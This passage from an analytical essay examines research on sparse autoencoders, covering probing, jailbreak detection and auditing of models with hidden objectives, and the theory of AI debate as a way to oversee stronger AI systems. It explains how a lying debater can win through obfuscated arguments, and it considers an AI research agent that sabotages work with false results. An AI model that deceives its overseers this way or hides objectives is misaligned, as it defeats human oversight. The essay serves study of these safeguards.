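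A high score could also be misleading. OpenAI's largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The bottom of the loss-recovered scale is GPT-4's performance with those activations deleted, which is so bad that even a poor reconstruction looks excellent by comparison. Gao and colleagues add that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent per token and reveal nothing of interest.

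As a check, Bricken and colleagues had also shuffled the weights of their language model in 2023, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. They saw this difference from the trained model's latents by reading examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* later reported that the usual scores can miss it.

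Adopters knew about the problem. The gated SAE paper warns that an SAE can score well and still be useless for interpretability, and cites an Anthropic update on this point. OpenAI's team proposed new measures. One checked whether an SAE had a latent for each of 61 properties that a good SAE might be expected to find, such as a text's positive tone. Another checked whether descriptions of latents were too broad. An earlier automated method had given a high score to the description "stop" for a unit that responded only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".

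The new measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Allowing more active latents improved scores on the first measure but made latents harder to describe. These teams questioned their metric while they were still improving their scores on it, which is some evidence against the belief that adopters lack the taste to question a metric. However, neither they nor Anthropic stopped to settle whether the metric was a good one.

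### Who changed the direction

Better activation functions did not change the basic approach. Researchers made a larger change by studying how latents work together to produce an answer, which they call finding circuits. The 2023 papers had begun this work. Huben and colleagues, for instance, took a latent that predicts a closing bracket and searched earlier layers for the latents that activate it.

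Anthropic pursued this in its scaling work, reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off its active latents one at a time to see which mattered for the answer, "Sacramento". The five with the most effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the steps a person might go through. When the question was about the team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

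Somebody reading a list of the most active latents would probably have missed these steps, because the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked and found nothing as clear on some other prompts. Anthropic's later circuit tracing takes this approach further, using transcoders, which learn to reproduce what part of a network does to its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations.

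Sharkey and Dan Braun, both from the Conjecture team, changed the training goal. With two co-authors, they trained SAEs to preserve the network's final output, because they thought an accurate reconstruction could still leave out whatever matters most for behaviour.

So the originators look like the main source of new directions, with an important exception. In 2024 Sam Marks and five co-authors used SAE latents to map circuits and then edit them. None of the six had co-written any of the SAE papers of 2022 and 2023, and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI both cite the work as a reason to be interested in SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested this next step, writing that splitting a model into components was only the beginning and that the larger job was to unravel its circuits.

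## Whether other groups could tell if sparse autoencoders were useful

Detecting concepts was an obvious way to test whether better SAEs were also more useful. Researchers already use linear probes to detect deception or dangerous requests. A probe built from a handful of SAE latents ought to need fewer examples, and pick up fewer accidental patterns, than one built from thousands of raw activations. In three large comparisons published in early 2025, SAEs did worse than simple alternatives.

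### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues gathered 113 datasets of text labelled with answers to yes-or-no questions. Some questions are simple, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and others are hard, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. They fed the texts to Gemma 2 9B, recorded its activations on the last token, and trained classifiers to answer the questions from those activations. For the SAE probe, they converted the activations into latents with Gemma Scope, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with classifiers trained on the raw activations using logistic regression, which is the usual linear probe, and four other standard methods.

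The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random yes example above a random no example. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

With this many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will score best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether a researcher who had SAE probes would do better than one who didn't. Each researcher tries every available method, picks the one with the best AUC on a validation set, and uses it on the test set. Suppose logistic regression gets 0.90 in validation and an SAE probe gets 0.91. The researcher with SAEs picks the SAE probe. If it gets 0.88 on the test set, where logistic regression would have got 0.90, having SAEs has lowered that researcher's test AUC by 0.02. Kantamneni and colleagues called this design a "quiver of arrows", with the SAE probe as the new arrow.

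Given plenty of balanced data, the researcher with SAEs picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because an SAE loses some information and a probe with enough data can do well without one. The experimenters then made the problem harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of yes examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

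They also tested the probes on eight datasets of text that differed from the training data. Ordinary logistic regression generally performed better. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it had never represented living rooms in general.

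The test has limits. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. They also used the same layer of the network for every dataset, which probably handicaps SAEs a little, since a concept that takes a few latents at one layer may take many at another. But they replicated the main results on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs that another group had trained.

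### How the promising results disappeared

Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had already run a similar test, reporting in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why their own results were different.

One possible reason was that Anthropic had used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs. Another was that it combined information from different parts of a text by taking each latent's highest strength, so one mention of a pathogen would be enough to activate the relevant latent. For a fair comparison, it also took the highest value of each dimension of the raw activations. But a single dimension usually means nothing on its own, and taking the maximum of each one separately mixes numbers from different words, which makes the baseline worse.

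Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one, which learns where in the text to look. If $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, its score for the whole text is

$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Training finds two directions: $v$ is the thing to detect, and $q$ determines how much each token counts.

At first, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Combining latents across the text raised this to 19.6%, which looked like the advantage that Anthropic had found. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

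The same thing happened when they used SAEs to find errors in data. CoLA is a well-known collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. A panel of three language models judged that about 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels were wrong. They then checked the sentences on which plain logistic regression disagreed with the labels and found the same kind of mistake, so the discovery had not required an SAE after all.

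In another dataset, which mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT, the best latent responded mainly to full stops. The AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. The researchers later found the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it responded most to punctuation.

They admit that their early conclusions in favour of SAEs no longer held once they compared SAEs with proper baselines. SAEs did keep some advantages. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, though the two were about equal over the whole set. Latents that came with descriptions were also a practical starting point, and an SAE can show several accidental patterns at once, while an ordinary classifier shows only the strongest.

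Researchers still disagree about baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares these results with a 2025 paper in which SAE classifiers did beat ordinary ones, which read only the last token. The survey concludes that the choice of baseline matters, but that nobody can attribute the whole disagreement to it without also matching the models, data and classifiers.

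### Detecting harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task with an obvious safety use, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a prompt that quotes a dangerous request but only asks the model to list synonyms for its key words.

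The team expected ordinary linear probes to do well on familiar prompts. They expected SAE probes to do better on new prompts because these probes should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

The results were the opposite. The linear probe's AUC on the new prompts was above 0.999. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on unseen prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

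Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by about 0.048 on new ones.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their SAEs or in the whole approach. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may be one and the SAEs failed to learn those concepts. The SAEs may also have represented accidental patterns as well as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. By the end, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should be expected to perform best.

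The comparison was also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe was trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the best SAE latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes.

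The team called its results disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. Those results and other groups' negative results together persuaded it. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines. It stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. It also speculated that the whole field had over-invested in SAEs.

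Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool and thought further research on them was worthwhile, but advised devoting much less of it to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team had tried to improve that trade-off with its own gated and JumpReLU designs.

### Steering a model

The third comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), came from Stanford and tested both concept detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. It used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

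| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows show that much of the SAEs' poor detection came from their latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is a respectable score, but counting words does about as well. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

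Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the descriptions using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched latents to tags, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several of the sites, steering then did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though it still trailed prompting.

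Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which seems about right. AxBench started from a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which they had found a well-matched latent. Their LoRA figure was also measured on AxBench's concepts, and prompting did better on their topics than on AxBench's, probably because the topics were simpler. They have shown that an SAE can steer a model fairly well towards a topic for which it has a clean latent, but it may have no such latent for the concept a user wants.

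### Whether the latents mean anything

An SAE could perform worse than a linear probe and still describe the network accurately. Other researchers have tested the accuracy of SAEs more directly, and their results make the usual scores harder to trust.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an SAE found. In their more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, four modern designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. The setting may have been unusually hard, because it packed the features into only 100 dimensions, where random directions overlap nearly five times as much as in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Still, a researcher who saw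 only the 71% could not have told how many features were missing.

They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping part of each SAE close to random. In one version, every latent's direction could turn at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on editing facts inside the model (0.73 against 0.72).

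This shows that good scores can't certify that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. The earlier result with randomly initialised transformers supports the same conclusion, though there the randomness was in the language model. The restricted SAEs still had plenty of room to learn, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it by turning 37 degrees. Their scores therefore don't show that normal SAEs learn nothing.

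Korznikov and colleagues also list two older problems. SAEs are very sensitive to their random starting point, so two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. The other problem is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate latent for snakes does. Anyone relying on the S latent to find every word beginning with S would miss some without knowing it.

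Average interpretability scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE would have an excellent average score because nearly all of its latents stand for particular pairs of tokens, even though a few incomprehensible latents represent everything else. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its six general quality measures did so badly that he advises against using them. At some settings, SAEs scored worse on these measures the longer they were trained. The most reliable measure was based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, which SAEBench had since adopted. Even this measure did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. On several other measures, which variant scored best depended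 on the random seed.

Reconstruction error gave by far the clearest readings in Chanin's audit. On most measures closer to usefulness, a small real gain would have been hard to tell from noise, which helps explain why the field spent so long on reconstruction error.

### Why the tests took over a year

The three comparisons appeared 15 to 17 months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. A baseline was available throughout that time, since linear probes date from 2016 and take little compute to train.

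Outsiders had to wait for good SAEs. All three comparisons relied on Gemma Scope, which DeepMind released in August 2024, ten months after Anthropic's paper. AxBench came out five months later, which is quick for a study of its size. Before Gemma Scope, a university group could have tested SAEs on small models, but the results might have been weak evidence about larger ones.

This doesn't explain the delay at the companies, which had SAEs much earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues blame the lack of a ground truth. Nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so researchers relied on substitutes such as reconstruction error. Before their own work, they knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team co-wrote one of them, which was about removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model. They also found few successes, and each concerned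 a single example.

An early failure would also have been easy to dismiss. In the first half of 2024, several teams were fixing well-known faults in SAEs, so a sceptic who showed that SAEs lost to linear probes would have heard that the next version might win. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones. That is a fair reason for patience, but also a reason to test early and repeat the test with each new design. Kantamneni and colleagues eventually did something like this with eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing on plentiful, balanced data, but the trend was not statistically significant.

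### Finding concepts nobody has named

The main defence of SAEs is that these tests used them for the wrong task. *Position*, which appeared in 2025 and became an ICML paper in 2026, distinguishes acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests already knows what to look for and can collect examples to train a linear probe. But someone who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks has nothing to train a probe on until they have an idea to test.

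To generate ideas of this kind, researchers train an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. In a 2025 study, this method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including prompting a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Rajiv Movva, who led that study, also co-wrote *Position*, so the defence relies partly on a co-author's own work. But the study did use the kind of baselines the critics had asked for.

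A latent's errors also matter less for discovery than for detection. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will work poorly. But a researcher who only takes from it the idea that protests might predict clicks can label every headline for protests directly and test those labels, so the latent's errors don't affect the test.

The equivalent in safety research is finding out that something is wrong with a model without knowing what. SAEs were among the tools in a 2025 Anthropic exercise in which teams investigated a model that the company had given a hidden objective. Smith and colleagues are particularly hopeful about this use, and their question-mark latent is a small example of it.

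Later evidence on auditing is less encouraging. *AuditBench* (2026) gives an AI agent different tools and measures how often it identifies a behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model. On one group of models, tools that look inside the network raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. That average covers five tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SAEs. On another group of models, the tools made almost no difference. The best tools that only talk to the model did better than those that look inside it, so SAEs now have to compete with good questioning as well as with linear probes.

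*Position* acknowledges that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case its distinction wouldn't justify more work on SAEs. It is also unclear how much discovery requires SAEs, since Kantamneni and colleagues found their datasets' hidden flaws with ordinary classifiers once they knew to try.

No result from 2026 overturns the negative ones, although some limit their scope. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), SAE latents beat ordinary activations by 0.034 to 0.303 at matching statements in Lean, a formal language for mathematical proofs, with their counterparts in three similar languages. They also beat a direct comparison of the text. On computer code, SAEs had mixed results against ordinary activations and did worse than the text comparison in all seven programming languages. Other research tries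 to fix the failures. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) addresses DeepMind's finding about unfamiliar prompts and reports a gain of about two percentage points in probing on a small model.

### Decline or correction

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Anthropic's from 2023, and the later designs did at least as well as Anthropic's in standard conditions. This suggests that the quality of SAE research did not fall as it spread, since the originators' SAEs should otherwise have been more useful. A fairer criticism is that adopters spent more than a year on improvements that made little or no difference to this kind of usefulness, though the originators had given them the goal they were working towards and were pursuing it too.

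The negative results look much more like a correction, since Anthropic had tested SAE classifiers first and adopters found the weakness in its baseline. Adopters mostly needed a willingness to keep strengthening the baseline after an encouraging result, and they needed no special knowledge of Anthropic's agenda. People can learn that kind of research taste in many fields.

It is less clear that people with no connection to the originators could have told whether sparse autoencoders were useful. Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, the joint first authors, were at MIT and did the work in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Their mentor was Neel Nanda, who had worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both their paper and DeepMind's study, so the two results are not fully independent. People one or two steps from the originators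 therefore did much of the correcting, which gives some support to the belief in local taste.

AxBench is the best evidence that judging whether SAEs were useful didn't depend on their originators. It was the earliest of the three papers, and none of its eight authors had worked on the SAE papers of 2022 and 2023. Several had their own methods for controlling models, including one introduced in the same paper that beat SAEs on both tasks. They had no stake in SAEs doing well and some interest in SAEs doing badly, which may be a better qualification for testing an agenda than closeness to its founders. But even they thanked Nanda for suggestions on how to choose the latents.

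## Whether the theory of debate advanced without its originators

Researchers still disagree about how to test whether an SAE is useful, but any competent mathematician can check a proof about debate. If a published agenda is enough to start from, outsiders should have been able to contribute to the theory. Dario Amodei, who wrote the 2018 paper with Irving and Christiano, went on to run Anthropic and did not co-write any of the later theory discussed below, so the question is mostly whether the theory advanced without the other two.

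### One path through an argument

Irving and colleagues explain debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One AI debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. A judge who likes warm weather would choose Bali at this point. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

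The full case for either destination is a tree that contains every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. The tree is too big to show a person, so the debaters follow one branch. If both are strong and choose their best move each time, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening was best. Under the rules, a debater who changes the subject should also lose. If Alice answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because she would have given up on Alaska.

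To see how far this could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice wins a debate about a question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. With no statements, the judge can answer only questions in P, the class of problems a polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone. With one statement from Alice, the judge can also answer questions in NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class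 of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half where she is lying, and they repeat the process on that half.

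| Range in dispute | Alice's claims about its halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to do some addition and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about $2^{100}$ numbers would take only 100 rounds.

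But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and for a range that large he would have to count an astronomical number of primes to find out. The theorem allows this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered a great deal. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that she found and fixed several flaws in the rules in quick succession, then got stuck on obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the mistake. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and the liar would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should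 be able to point to it.

Number theory provides a cleaner example. Alice claims that a number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime, but it does not find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them (RSA encryption depends on this). Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which. He guesses a range, she divides it into ten more, and they repeat this until one number is left. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so the judge sees that Alice was right about it.

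In this example it is easier to lie than to refute a lie, so the central claim of the 2018 paper fails. Irving thinks the problem could affect any method that uses AI systems to help supervise AI systems more capable than people, though he isn't certain that it will.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano also introduced cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question a separate copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. This makes it harder for the opponent to keep a lie consistent. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the rule in doubly-efficient debate, which removes the need for unlimited computing power.

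In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

A harder version allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice loses unless close to three-quarters of them say it has such a flaw.

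Tiny errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times as much. The number of judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but does not depend on the length of the argument. When $K$ is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, and a version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants.

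The more serious limitation is that Alice must write an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. This prevents the trick with the ten ranges, because she would have to show her work for every possible factor. But an AI system may know things that no argument of practical length can establish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended by asking whether some other model could cover those cases while still preventing obfuscated arguments.

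### Betting on the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to arguments that branch. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that part in the same way, and a human judges the last part they reach.

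Suppose one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick inside that part, his error falls to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from the obfuscation.

The general proof shows that Bob can find estimates that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. His effort is comparable to hers in theory, but it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. For ten parts that factor is about a billion, so the result is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

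The new protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Bob can give slightly low estimates to many parts of a correct argument, and if the conclusion needs every part to be true, these small errors add up. The theorem therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts rarely change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies could be badly flawed before the majority was in danger. Alice must also be able to correctly answer every question that comes up in her argument.

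Bob is protected whether or not Alice's argument is stable. If she can offer only an unstable argument, she loses on average, even if her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail, and unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

A year after the first version appeared, Irving said of obfuscated arguments that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He had just co-written a partial solution, but it depends on stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. He told 80,000 Hours that theorists also cannot yet prove that supervision methods of this kind would work, even in a toy model that treats a superintelligent AI as a collection of very good rules of thumb.

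### Corrections and additions by outsiders

The main theorem in the first version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong. UK AISI's website lists only Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras as authors. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the revised version of July 2026. The error was in the definition of stability, which limited changes in the conditional probability of each part (how likely the part is to be true given the answers to others), but the proof needed a limit on the probability of each part by itself.

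In October 2026 the three of them and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this game, Alice divides her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses immediately, or choose a part to debate further.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it. If Alice says that 50 of them do, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, because one bad paper would overturn its conclusion. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by picking one at random.

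Suppose that each paper depends on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more. Bob would find a falsehood at the bottom at least once in every 64 attempts on average, so about 300 attempts would catch Alice 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining almost a million claims. Alice's argument about the ten ranges would fail at once under these rules, because a factor in any of them would prove her wrong.

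Prover-estimator debate protects Bob only on average across many questions, and his winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. The new protocol works for each individual question, and following it honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues add that training towards this kind of equilibrium is much more stable in practice.

They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask for judgements but assumes nothing about how people make them. They say all earlier theory of debate treated judgement this way, so theorists now have to stop doing so to extend debate to more problems.

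In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), a group at MIT, removed the second debater. They object that debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. (Their first author is Liyan Chen, not the Lijie Chen who helped correct the earlier theorem.) Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful system, but those results fail when the work depends on a black box such as human judgement. Irving and colleagues added a second debater to get around this problem.

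Other researchers proved in 2025 that no single-system method can work for every computation that uses a black box. Chen and colleagues therefore considered two special cases. In the first, the black box has a simple algebraic structure, which they suggest could suit a database. In the second, which they find natural for human judgement, the computation is robust, meaning that its result doesn't change if a small share of the judgements are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the judgements instead of repeating them all. If up to 1% of them can be wrong without changing the result, the verifier needs on the order of a hundred checks, multiplied by factors that depend on the version of the protocol.

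Robustness is very similar to stability. Li and colleagues show that, for a single step of an argument, it is a special case of their own condition. Chen and colleagues cite the prover-estimator paper, so they didn't discover the idea entirely independently. But they approached the problem from cryptography and ended up with nearly the same condition for work that depends on human judgement.

### What a safety case would need

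Proving that honesty wins a game is a long way from showing that an AI system is safe to use. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at UK AISI, sets out what would have to be true in between. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument depends on four claims:

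1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mostly support the second claim. They describe how debaters would behave if training had found very good strategies, but not whether it will find them. Buhl's sketch therefore also needs exploration guarantees, meaning assurance that the agent tried enough alternatives in training and did not settle into a dishonest strategy. In its launch post, Resolution calls debate "useless" if practical training can't reach its good equilibria.

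The choice of theorem also affects the fourth claim. Under its assumptions, prover-estimator debate leads to correct answers on all but a small fraction of questions. That error rate may be acceptable for a coding assistant, but a saboteur might need to lie only a few times, about the results that matter most. Li and colleagues' protocol would fit the safety case better because its guarantee covers every question, but only if the questions have stable arguments.

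### Where Irving went

Much of this theory appeared wherever Irving was working. At OpenAI he wrote the original proposal and hired Barnes. He then moved to DeepMind, where he co-wrote the paper on doubly-efficient debate. Prover-estimator debate and the safety-case sketch date from his time as chief scientist of UK AISI.

UK AISI also brought established mathematicians into the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, including Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers. Szegedy had co-written one of the papers behind the PCP theorem, a famous result about checking a proof by reading only a few bits of it.

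Their paper introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. It proves that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. One debater writes down the output of every gate, the other gives the address of one that is wrong, and the judge reads the address, that gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the limit is about 23 bits. The model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the result does not help with obfuscated arguments.

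However, the paper gives pure mathematicians a reason to study debate. If someone showed that a suitable problem with $n$ bits of input requires the judge to read at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits, they would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about $5n$ gates, and improving it is a well-known open problem.

Irving left UK AISI in 2026 because it was better for his family to return to the United States. In June he launched Resolution, initially called Sequent, with researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. His co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

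The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has since given Resolution a $160 million grant, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Debate is one of several areas Resolution might work on, and the final list will depend on which research directors join, according to its launch post. So Coefficient Giving is mainly funding a group of researchers and their way of working, and much less any one agenda.

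Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau moved from the institute's alignment team to Resolution with Irving, and others from the team joined them. The institute's work after Irving left is therefore a poor test of whether its research depended on him, because the loss of several experienced colleagues at once could explain any drop in quality just as well.

### Who wrote the theory

Whether Irving or Christiano co-wrote a paper is easier to establish than how much their ideas influenced it:

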